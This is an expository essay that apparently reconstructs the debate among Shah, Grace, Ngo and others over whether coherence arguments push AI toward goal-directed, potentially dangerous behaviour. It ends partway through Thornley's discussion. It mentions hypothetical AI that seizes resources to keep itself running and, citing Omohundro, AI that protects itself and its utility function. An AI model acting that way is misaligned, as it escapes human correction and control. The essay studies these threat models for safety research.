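# Katja Grace on coherence arguments as a force toward goal-directedness

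## Coherence arguments and Shah's objection to them

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. They are meant to show that an agent whose preferences do not fit the mathematical pattern of expected utility maximization can end up worse off by its own standards. Writers on AI risk adopted these arguments because they seem to justify predicting that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals, without examining the system itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this prediction does not follow. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that incoherence still creates pressure toward pursuing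 goals, even if nothing guarantees that result.

### Expected utility and the money pump

To maximize expected utility, an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and estimates how probable each outcome is under each action open to it. It then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summing over all outcomes o.

Suppose an agent gives an apple a utility of 10, a pear 6 and no fruit 0. A coin flip between an apple and nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes a guaranteed pear instead. If the chance of the apple is 70 percent, the gamble is worth 7, so the agent gambles. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit this rule of maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

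The simplest way to be incoherent is to have circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written primarily by Grace, gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to none. The person would pay some tiny amount to act on each of these preferences. Suppose that amount is one cent, and the person starts with an apple and a dollar.

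| Swap | Fruit held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | $1.00 |
| apple for quince | quince | $0.99 |
| quince for pear | pear | $0.98 |
| pear for apple | apple | $0.97 |

The trader wanted every swap, but ends up with the original apple and three cents less. Each further round would lose another three cents. The loss matters to the trader because the money could have bought fruit. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. No set of utilities could explain the trader's choices, because a quince would need a higher utility than an apple, an apple a higher utility than a pear, and a pear a higher utility than a quince. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to bring these arguments into AI safety, illustrates the same circular preferences with onion, pineapple and mushroom pizzas in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019).

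Circular preferences are only one way of failing to fit the pattern. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same odds, into two gambles does not change which of them it prefers.
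- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The fruit trader violates transitivity. If an agent satisfies all four axioms, three numbers, one per fruit, are enough to determine how it would choose between any two gambles over three fruits. There are infinitely many such gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of an apple, 20 percent of a pear and 30 percent of a quince. Philosophers call this kind of result a representation theorem. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says that an agent that meets the constraints "can be represented as having certain numerical beliefs and desires", which leaves open whether anything inside the agent resembles those numbers.

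### The argument from coherence to danger

Grace reconstructs the case that Shah was attacking, without endorsing it, roughly as follows.

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will, in at least some situations, make choices that are strictly worse by its own lights than those of some alternative strategy. The situations may never arise.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own lights. The processes that produce it, its own efforts and selection among competing systems all push it that way.
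3. So advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility. It will stop removing inconsistencies where removing another is not worth the cost, and humans will probably be unable to anticipate the ones that remain.
4. Maximizing expected utility is pretty much the same as being goal-directed, the goal being whatever the agent has given high utility.
5. Highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. They would probably beat humans at getting what they want, so any mismatch between their goals and human ones is a serious risk.

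The third step follows from the first two. Shah supports its last clause by arguing that if people could notice a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too, and would fix it unless doing so was not worth the trouble. Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that no theorem shows what the premise asserts. Shah does not challenge that premise and objects instead to the fourth.

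### Any behavior maximizes something

Shah relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed". Grace takes him to mean roughly behavior that looks to a human observer as if it is aimed at something, such as acting similarly across situations and accruing resources. The question is whether an agent that maximizes expected utility must look goal-directed in this sense, and Shah's answer relies on a construction he credits to earlier work.

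Take any agent at all and write down its policy, meaning the action it takes after each possible history of the world up to that moment. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and any other policy scores less. So the agent maximizes U perfectly, and the same recipe works for any possible agent, whatever it does.

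Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Say that it jerks left, then right, then right again. Under its own U that earns three points out of three, while a robot that opened with a jerk to the right would forfeit the first point and could reach two at most. (The recipe needs a small repair where an action can end the run early. If the second twitch breaks the robot, one that skipped it could survive to collect more points later. Setting utility to zero for good after the first departure from the policy removes that advantage.)

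Shah's robot just twitches; it does not want to. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), distinguishes it from a robot that maximizes the probability of its twitching, which both of them would consider dangerous because it might seize resources to make sure that it never breaks down. If Shah's robot breaks down on Thursday, then U gives its highest value to breaking down on Thursday. Shah gives two other examples, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A and an agent that follows a randomly chosen policy. Nobody can money-pump any of the three, and Shah doubts that the robot has preferences, in the ordinary English sense, that a money pump could exploit.

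The theorem's four axioms rule out almost nothing here because most of them concern gambles, and an observer who knows exactly which history each action leads to has no gambles to check. Transitivity still applies, but the observer can satisfy it trivially by ranking the history that happened above the ones that did not. Even the fruit trader, whose choices are circular when described by the fruit in hand, is consistent when the choices are described by entire histories, since the trader might have wanted to go from an apple to a quince to a pear and back to an apple while paying three cents.

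Grace makes the same point with a trip to Paris. A traveler pays to fly out, pays again to fly back, and ends up at home with less money, much as the fruit trader ends up with an apple and less money. An airline that claimed to have money-pumped the traveler would be wrong, since the traveler wanted to go to Paris for a bit and then come home. The trip looks like a loss only if one compares its start and end and ignores the middle. Grace concludes that being rational does not limit what an agent may want, or require it to care about the small units into which larger situations can be cut. The twitching robot is the extreme case. On Grace's reading, one can describe it as wanting the right twitch at each moment, as wanting the whole course of the universe that happens to include those twitches, or as being indifferent to everything.

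One way to make the theorem constrain behavior again is to let utility depend only on snapshots (the state of the world at a single time), not on histories. Shah agrees that this makes the theorem more interesting. But snapshots cannot capture everything people care about (the traveler to Paris would count as irrational), and he sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI system's utility function would be over snapshots. Anyone who makes that assumption has to support it with an argument other than coherence.

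### Intelligence, prediction and slightly wrong goals

One objection is that the robot is stupid, whereas the worry was about superintelligent machines. Shah replies that such an agent could in principle be intelligent. It might know how the world will develop and how to intervene to bring about different outcomes, but not act on that knowledge. Someone who opened it up would find a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the agent does. A critic who says this does not count as intelligence has put goals into the definition. Shah wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would ever build such an agent, but points out that the argument then rests on facts about the people who build AI.

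Fernandez accepts Shah's objection as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" over and over. A program that predicts it by modeling the whole universe and then maximizing U would be longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, by contrast, the easiest way to guess the next move is to ask what one would do to win. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it, and he expects this to be true of most systems more intelligent than their observers.

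The proposal shows how empty U is, since nobody could have used it to predict any of the twitches, but it does less to rescue the old argument. In a comment on Fernandez's post, Shah objected that many people's best model of their own laptop is that it has a goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. More importantly, Fernandez's expectation about intelligent systems is a further claim, which he leaves for another occasion and which no coherence theorem implies.

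The construction also weakens the fifth premise, at least in its common version, which says that even a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a sore toe. Small errors become frightening when they concern a high-level concept, such as whether people care about their experiences matching reality, and functions built from such concepts are a small, special subset of all possible utility functions. Shah would restate the warning as one about slightly incorrect goals, to which the coherence theorems don't apply.

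He finds the same order of reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by Steve Omohundro often cited for the view that AI systems will protect themselves and their utility functions. Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, and derives expected utility maximization from there. The old argument requires the opposite inference, from maximization to goals.

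### Entailment and likelihood

Grace summarizes the objection in three steps. Any observable sequence of behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Knowing that a creature maximizes expected utility therefore implies nothing about how it will behave, so it doesn't imply that the creature will look goal-directed. She adds a fourth step to show that the dispute is about more than a word. Someone could define "goal-directed" broadly enough to cover all behavior, and coherence would then imply it, but goal-directedness in that sense could not imply danger, because plenty of behavior isn't dangerous.

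Shah's objection is logically sound, since nobody can deduce that a machine has goals from the premise alone that it is intelligent or coherent. Richard Ngo reviewed the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and also found Shah broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested.

Shah distinguishes two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI, that intelligence alone implies it and that humans are particularly likely to build it, and his 2018 post argues only against the first. He even expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce such behavior. That is a judgment about which utility functions are likely, whereas the construction of U shows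 only that a coherent twitching robot is possible, not how often training, design or competition would produce one. Grace's reply depends on this difference between possibility and likelihood, since an agent whose actual preferences conflict has an incentive to change however coherent it looks from outside. Shah later wrote in a comment on her post that he had meant only to deny that a superintelligent agent must care about something in the first place.

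## Grace's 2021 argument that inner conflict creates a force

Grace's first reply to Shah is that he asks what coherence logically implies, but predicting what AI systems will do requires knowing which behavior is likely. Shah's construction shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of a sequence of behavior to zero. Coherence could still make some behavior far more likely than the rest. Similarly, hunger doesn't logically rule out sitting still, but hungry people mostly eat. Grace grants that humans could build a coherent twitching robot if they tried hard, but she objects to using Shah's argument more widely as a reason to doubt that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals.

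One could restate Shah's point in terms of probability. If every agent already counts as coherent, coherence gives no agent a reason to change and makes no behavior more likely than any other. Grace's second reply is meant to block this argument. Coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behavior. Inventing a utility function that fits the behavior doesn't remove a conflict inside the agent. The agent is still under pressure to resolve that conflict, and doing so will often change its behavior.

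### Three routes to change

Coherence arguments, Grace writes, are not going to "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". They matter only insofar as they describe incentives in the world, and agents, designers and competitors can respond to those incentives without ever having heard of the arguments. She calls the incentives coherence forces and sees three main routes by which they could act:

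1. The agent reforms its own incoherent preferences.
2. The process that produces the agent makes it more coherent, through deliberate design or through selection for success.
3. Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

Grace develops only the first route. She expects the other two to be similar but says she has not thought them through. This omission matters because the second route is the easiest to see in current practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes reinforcement learning as the dominant technique for training AI agents. A numerical reward function scores the agent's actions and so explicitly encodes an objective. If trading in circles lowers the agent's score, training will tend to remove the habit, even if the agent never notices or minds its own inconsistencies.

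An agent's makers do not always push it toward coherence, though. Grace imagines an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent and simply value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the two of them together have still done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. On the later AI Impacts page, Grace doubts that coherence gives the owner any reason to do so beyond wanting an AI that shares the owner's preferences. Giving the AI those preferences would make it coherent if they were consistent, but might not otherwise.

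### Conflict behind consistent behavior

To illustrate the first route, Grace supposes that the twitching robot, which she names Alex, has actual preferences, and that they don't all favor this elaborate series of twitches. If Alex is self-aware enough to see this and able to correct it, it will, and the twitching will change. An observer who had explained the twitches as exactly what Alex wanted would have missed the reason for the change.

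Her more realistic case is Assistant-Bot, which arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers to buy one for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. The first membership would have covered the evenings for $5, so the user loses $1 a week, or $52 a year.

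A charitable observer can still call this coherent, since Assistant-Bot might like agreeing to things or prefer to keep talking to the gym's sales bot. Grace asks the reader to suppose a more ordinary explanation, that Assistant-Bot wants the user to have a membership, prefers a better membership to a worse one, and wants the user to have money, but gives these preferences different strengths in different comparisons. It treated the mornings as worth at least $2 a week when it upgraded, but no more than $1 when it took the discount. Any single value would have prevented the loss. Above $2, Assistant-Bot would have kept the $7 membership and turned down the discount, and below $2 it would never have upgraded.

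Assistant-Bot already prefers money to nothing, and its policy gives away money for nothing, so it has a reason to change the policy. Since the policy arises from something like preferences, Grace thinks the natural way to change it is to make those preferences more consistent. A commenter on Grace's post, romeostevensit, suggested that a creature might instead install a hack against the particular money pump it faces, which would relieve the pressure for a more thorough change. For example, Assistant-Bot could adopt a rule against taking discounts after upgrades and still value mornings at $2 in one conversation and $1 in the next. So the argument is strongest for agents that face too many kinds of loss to patch one at a time.

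All of this assumes that an agent has preferences distinct from its behavior. Grace defends the assumption with an example of two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying hanging out in the car. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from the street, but the first couple will probably stay, while the second will hopefully settle their argument and drive off. Grace thinks a single agent can be like the second car, because the physical mechanisms that produce its behavior can conflict. Humans certainly find conflicts among their own preferences and try to resolve them.

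The car example shows that identical behavior can have different causes, and that the causes matter for what happens next. It also makes the case look easier than it is, because each partner is a person who can say what he or she wants, whereas we can't ask part of a neural network what it wants. Grace concedes that even the word "preferences" may mislead, since incoherent preferences don't jointly rank anything. She leans toward "decision criteria", such as a disposition to choose X when the options are X and Y. An agent's criteria might be pairwise comparisons that run in a circle, a table of situations and actions, or noisy feelings about the options combined with rules against, say, choosing out of selfishness. How reform would change an agent depends partly on which of these it has.

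### From coherence to goal-directedness

Grace argues that an agent's starting point makes some results of reform much more likely than others. This is her answer to the objection, which Shah's construction might suggest, that nothing follows about agents' behavior even if they do become more coherent. She offers four hypotheses about where reform tends to lead, which she calls initially plausible guesses on a topic too big for her post.

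The first hypothesis is that a reformed agent will look much like its earlier self, but less conflicted. Take an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. It might trade 15 blue balls for a red one and then trade the red one back for 10, losing five blue balls. Grace expects such an agent to end up valuing a red ball at exactly 12 blue balls, and so refuse both trades. She thinks it much less likely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of red and blue purchases, for red squares, or for riding a dolphin. This seems right for an agent that edits itself deliberately, because an agent that cares about balls has a reason to go on caring about them. It is less obviously right for training, which makes whatever changes raise the reward, regardless of what the agent wanted before.

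Next, Grace argues that coherence reduces waste, which lets an agent push harder toward its goals. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving will get less far in any direction than either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next. It will waste a lot of effort even if none of the three schemes against the others.

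This is the best supported of the four, at least where the conflict is between outcomes, but an agent can stop wasting resources without becoming fully coherent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives the example of someone who values dogs and diamonds. That person can come to make large-scale plans that don't waste resources that could lead to more of either, without gaining a single utility function that applies in all contexts. The essay connects this to shard theory, an account of learning in which values are context-dependent influences on decisions that reinforcement strengthens or weakens. If that account is correct, an agent might eliminate most of its waste and still stop well short of maximizing expected utility. It would still be better at getting dogs and diamonds than before, so Grace's hypothesis about the direction of change would hold.

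Grace's third hypothesis, which combines the first two, is that agents generally become more goal-directed individually as they become more coherent. She contrasts this with the possibility that reform raises the average while making many agents less goal-directed. For example, an agent that valued red balls inconsistently might become more coherent by coming to want a dolphin ride, but look much less goal-directed in a world with lots of balls and no dolphins within reach. An agent that settles on 12 blue balls would still trade balls as before, with a little less waste. The hypothesis therefore depends on reform leaving an agent's wants mostly in place. If reform often replaced them, the argument from waste would support only the claim about averages.

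Finally, Grace thinks that reform will rarely end in a twitching robot or an agent that is indifferent to everything, because few starting points lead there. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about normal things such as money, points and clicks, and would then become more consistent and shrewd about them. The premise about starting preferences is a fact about what people build, which is the kind of premise Shah had asked for. Conflicts sometimes end in inactivity, as when the couple in the second car give up on the outing and go back indoors, and this more ordinary exception is a bigger problem for accounts of this kind than twitching is.

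Taken together, the hypotheses suggest to Grace that coherence forces favor goal-directedness, and therefore at least weakly favor danger. She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since an incentive can exist and be too weak to matter. Her evidence for caution is that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail on the Allais paradox. In its standard form, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people take the chance at $5 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the two choices require:

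0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

0.11 × u($1 million) < 0.10 × u($5 million)

No utility function satisfies both. Grace doesn't put much weight on the comparison with humans, because computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years. Humans may also have faced forces toward apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

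### What Grace and Shah agreed on

Shah replied in the comments under Grace's post that she had mistaken the view he was arguing against. He agreed that her argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but he said this assumes goal-directedness from the start. He was criticizing a version of the argument he used to hear often, which started from superintelligence alone. He thought a superintelligent system probably would care about things, but that this depended on how people built it. A superintelligent expert system might not, and he found it questionable at best to describe GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, as caring about anything.

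Grace responded by splitting "has goals" in two. A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximizing expected utility. The argument in dispute then becomes:

1. There will be superintelligent machines.
2. They will weakly have goals, for various reasons.
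3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform so that it strongly has goals.
4. So there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

She asked Shah whether he rejected only the second step, and he answered, "Yes, that's basically right." They also agreed that very little is known about the third step. Grace pictured a gradient of goal-directedness, with a force that pulls less goal-directed things toward more. She thought the force probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all. Above that, it might become substantial immediately or stay weak until a system is close to maximally goal-directed. Shah said he did not know how strong the effect was either.

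Some of the disagreement had been about the word "imply". Grace had always taken coherence arguments to cover only the step from weakly to strongly having goals, so she read Shah as denying that step. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, pointed out that "imply" tends to be probabilistic in ordinary speech, whereas Shah meant logical implication. He suggested "entail", the word now used in the title *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

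Grace's post therefore partly answers Shah. It is a good reply to the claim, which many readers took from him, that coherence has no bearing on how AI will behave, but it does not explain why an intelligent system would have any goals to make consistent. At the second step of her restated argument, Grace writes, "Probably other arguments go in here." Training on rewards might supply one, but that argument would be based on how people make AI systems, not on coherence theorems. In the summary she then wrote for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, the pressure applies only to systems with "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

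The scale from weak to strong goal-directedness may be too simple. Under Grace's post, the commenter A_Raybould observed that people pursue several goals they cannot all maximize at once, and are often satisfied with a compromise among them. Single-minded forms of directedness, such as obsession and addiction, have not come to dominate among intelligent animals. A force toward goal-directedness could therefore exist without pushing minds toward the narrow, relentless kind, although the commenter allowed that humans may not have been around long enough for that kind to dominate.

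### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo did not think that the post addressed his main concern. He thought the debate lacked an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximizer, and that a better probabilistic argument that AI will become one could not supply it. Shah had shown that a purely behavioral definition covers every agent. Grace appealed to internal preferences instead, but she suggested in a footnote that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That again defines preferences by behavior, so Ngo considered her account open to the same criticism. He said he didn't know what it meant to claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and doubted that anyone else did, though he did not call the claim false.

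Ngo had run into the same difficulty. He later added a note to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* saying that he was no longer confident in its two definitions, though he stood by its broad thrust. The difficulty matters because somebody would have to find the strengths of a trained system's preferences, whereas Grace can say that Assistant-Bot's are inconsistent because she made it up. *Math for AI safety* describes inverse reinforcement learning, a subfield that tries to deduce from an agent's behavior what utility it is effectively maximizing. The same work says that a theory able to predict that utility from how an agent was trained would be an important advance.

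Ngo illustrated the problem with health points in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, for instance that having more is always good. This would not show that more health points are good for real humans, because nobody has said what a human's health points are. Describing them as an internal feature, "like the tendency to die in a range of circumstances", would not help much. Similarly, Ngo thinks that expected utility is clearly related to something real, but that people don't yet understand the relation well, and that the formalism makes arguments that rely on it look stronger than they are.

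Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, loved the analogy but used it to argue the other side in a reply under Grace's post. He imagined a proof that the best strategy for a doctor deciding which patients to treat first involves giving each person a number of health points. A person who reached zero would very probably die, and similar injuries would remove similar numbers of points from different people, so a bullet in the thigh would take five points from anyone. Kokotajlo argued that such a proof would be a massive step forward in understanding health and risk, even though it would assume a notion of damage that others would still have to define.

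Ngo agreed that such a system would be great if it helped doctors to prioritize, and compared this to the use of utilities in economics. He expected things to go badly if doctors also used it to design an artificial liver, by aiming for the liver with the most health points, because the concept is not well defined at the level of cells, tissues or metabolic pathways, where a designer has to understand a liver. He thought that understanding goals similarly requires understanding concepts, instincts and desires and the roles they play in thinking as a whole. Kokotajlo's reply defends the general claim that an agent with conflicting preferences could do better by its own standards. Ngo's answer is a stronger objection to Grace's hypotheses about reform, because they predict how the preferences inside an agent will change.

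## Whether an incoherent agent would reform, and toward what

Grace's hypotheses about reform take for granted that an agent with conflicting preferences will do something about them. Two weeks after her post, on the AI Impacts page of 8 April 2021, she listed roughly what has to hold for that to happen if nobody outside the agent steps in:

1. The agent can detect the incoherence.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
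3. The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
4. The agent is in a position to change its own preferences.

Any of these conditions can fail. An inconsistency may involve all of an agent's preferences at once, and those preferences may be hard to access or not even well defined. A fruit trader who rarely meets anyone selling quinces has little to lose from an inconsistency involving them. A smoker can wish not to want cigarettes and still want them. The third condition is the strangest, because an agent that has lost three cents by trading in a circle could conclude that it should stop, but it could also reason that each swap was worth a cent to it, so losing the three cents must have been good.

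Grace therefore says that agents generally have an incentive to become coherent, which may or may not change a given agent at a given time. This incentive pushes minds toward coherence, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". She leaves open how strong it is and does not claim that it is weak.

Grace's evidence that the force has limits is that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. The four conditions suggest one reason why this habit has lasted. People can see the conflict once somebody does the arithmetic, but hardly anyone meets this pair of choices outside an experiment, so the inconsistency probably does them very little harm. An AI system that handled gambles all day might lose more from it. Grace also notes that the strength of the force depends on how hard it is to reform, which depends on the machinery available for doing so. If engineers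 can alter and retest a system overnight, the long history of human incoherence is a poor guide to how long the system's incoherence will last.

### Patches and rivals

Full coherence is presumably hard to achieve, so a simple workaround like the one romeostevensit suggested under Grace's post is often worthwhile. Suppose the fruit trader adopts a rule never to buy back a fruit it has already sold. It will still pay to trade its apple for a quince and the quince for a pear, ending up two cents poorer with a fruit it likes less than the apple. The rule prevents it from losing more than that, but its preferences are as circular as before. Whether it has any reason to reform further depends on how many other traps it meets. Romeostevensit expected the pressure to become coherent to be strongest in environments that money-pump agents most reliably.

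Other agents can make an environment much worse for an incoherent agent. *Agency and Coherence*, a short and openly speculative essay, describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes that change their surroundings. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third and the third back into the first. Others never return to an earlier situation, so they reach any given situation more reliably, and selection favors them when that situation helps them reproduce. In lifeless surroundings, an incoherent replicator falls into a trap only by chance. Once coherent agents exist, they seek out incoherent ones to exploit. A victim might notice after a round or two and stop trading, but several exploiters could spread the trades over years.

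Grace argues that because developers mostly train a machine learning model in isolation, training pushes it toward coherence less strongly than a world full of scheming rivals would, though enough of this weaker pressure could add up. This is a thought experiment and doesn't measure either pressure. It suggests that observing a system in training could lead people to underestimate the pressure it will face when deployed among competitors. Grace thinks competition probably matters even for systems without preferences, since it favors those that consistently value the resources they need to survive.

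Coherence also takes time, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. Suppose one agent never errs and needs one unit of time per step, while another errs on 1 percent of its steps but needs only 0.99 units. The second agent's chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5 percent for 68 steps and just under 50 percent for 69. So on any task of up to 68 steps, the second agent will usually finish first. The commenter granted that the calculation no longer applies once a coherent agent is there to exploit the errors, but someone or something has to produce that agent first.

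### Whether the agent has a reason to reform

Grace's 2021 post assumed that an incoherent agent would want to become coherent. In a footnote, she wrote that she was unsure whether such an agent should want this by its own lights, though she guessed that in practice such agents often do. She has explained this doubt at more length elsewhere, and it is more fundamental than a doubt about how strong the force toward coherence is.

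This argument starts from the same idea as her third condition. An agent with a coherent utility function is worse off if it loses a cent for nothing. For the agent with circular preferences, losing the cent is equivalent to losing some food it likes, but also to a series of swaps it likes. Why should the agent reform because of the first equivalence and ignore the second?

Grace then argues that a small inconsistency spreads. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars it has. It starts with four apples and no money.

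| Trade | Apples | Money |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | $0 |
| sell four apples at $1 each | 0 | $4 |
| buy two apples at $2 each | 2 | $0 |

The agent was indifferent to every trade, so by implication it is indifferent between four apples and two. It could also reverse the trades by selling two apples at $2 each and buying four at $1 each. If it sells an apple for $1 and buys one back for $2, it loses a dollar, and if it buys one for $1 and sells it for $2, it gains a dollar. By repeating and combining such trades, it can get from any whole number of apples and dollars to any other while being indifferent to each step. The inconsistency also affects how it values other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth one apple at one price and two apples at the other.

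Grace compares having incoherent preferences to accepting a contradiction in logic, from which anything follows. An agent that can assign any value to anything can conclude that it would be better to become more coherent, or less. She allows that the incoherence might be confined to a limited region, and observes that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good. People also seem to her to become more coherent over time, and she wanted to know why, preferably through an explanation that would also apply to alien AI minds.

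The fullest reply came from a commenter who began with preferences about future states of the world. In the commenter's example, a prize winner can choose among five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, and five plates that are just OK. The winner prefers the larger set to the five lovely plates because the extra plates are free, the OK plates to the larger set because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the OK ones because they are better. The commenter thought this circle plausible for many people, because nobody can hold a whole situation in mind and each comparison makes different features stand out. If each swap costs 25 cents, then after three swaps the winner has the five lovely plates again and 75 cents less. The winner will probably then compare this position with the original one, which was better in one respect and worse in none.

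On this account, people gradually learn to notice when two of their preferences work against each other, and the habit sticks because it lets them satisfy all of their preferences better at once. This breaks Grace's symmetry, because a change toward less coherence offers no such gain. But it does so only for a mind that remembers where it started, compares that directly with where it is now, and gives the comparison more weight than the chain of swaps in between. People seem to be like this, and whether an AI system is depends on how it works. The habit also removes less incoherence than it might appear to, since a prizewinner who stops after three swaps has stopped losing money but may still have no consistent ranking of the plates.

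### Repairs that change nothing

*One path to coherence* points out that an agent with circular preferences that wants to reform can't look up the right repair in those preferences, because if they contained a correct answer there would have been no circle. It also can't choose the new utility function that scores best on its old one, because it doesn't have an old one. The essay suggests that the agent could instead preserve its existing behavior by making its preferences conditional. The fruit trader, for instance, could want a quince when holding an apple, a pear when holding a quince, and an apple when holding a pear. It would then be coherent but would still pay three cents a round.

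This result is awkward for Grace's hypothesis that coherence reduces waste. The trader behaves as before, and the money it spends has stopped counting as wasted only because it now wants what it buys. An agent that met her third condition would not choose this repair, since it wants to stop losing money. The repair might still occur if an agent or a training process put more weight on preserving behavior.

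A repair can also aim at the right problem and miss. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, imagines an agent with these preferences:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It prefers them directly, but pears beat apples, apples beat bananas, and bananas are as good as oranges. So it adjusts the value of oranges to equal that of pears:

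apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The repaired preferences are still circular. Grace calls them exactly as incoherent as the old ones, which is right in the sense that no utility function fits either set. But the agent now loses two cents per round of trades instead of three. Before the repair, an agent holding an apple would pay a cent to swap it for a pear, pay a cent to swap the pear for an orange, swap the orange for a banana for free, and pay a cent to get the apple back. After the repair, it swaps the pear for the orange for free as well.

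Grace stops here, but the example is easy to continue. If the agent repairs the conflict between pears and apples in the same way, a round costs it one cent, and if it then sets apples equal to bananas, its preferences no longer form a circle. The agent is now coherent about fruit and doesn't care which fruit it gets. Grace had thought that reform would rarely end in indifference to everything, but here a series of individually sensible corrections produces a small version of that outcome.

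Grace suspects that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, and says she doesn't know whether the example is a good model of how real systems would change. One reply is that the worry concerns the most capable AI systems, which are unlikely to fail such a simple task, and that an agent that values the fruits only as a means to something else can look up their market prices. That seems right for things an agent wants in order to trade them, but it helps less with things the agent values for their own sake, because market prices don't determine how much it ought to care about them. The reply also leaves standing Grace's narrower conclusion that an agent that repeatedly takes whichever step toward coherence its current thinking suggests is not guaranteed to get closer to maximizing some sensible utility function.

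### Stopping short of expected utility

All of these repairs are meant to produce a single consistent ranking. Elliott Thornley's 2023 argument against coherence theorems implies that an agent can protect itself without one.

Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference between a pair of options. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, and one more bill in either pot would settle the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might well leave them still undecided. If so, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps, so an agent that has one cannot be an expected utility maximizer.

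Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with the two-step money pump that is supposed to exploit agents with preferential gaps. Here A is the egg, A-minus is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a preferential gap between B and each of them.

1. The agent can keep A or give it up for the chance to make a second choice.
2. If it gives up A, it can choose B or A-minus.

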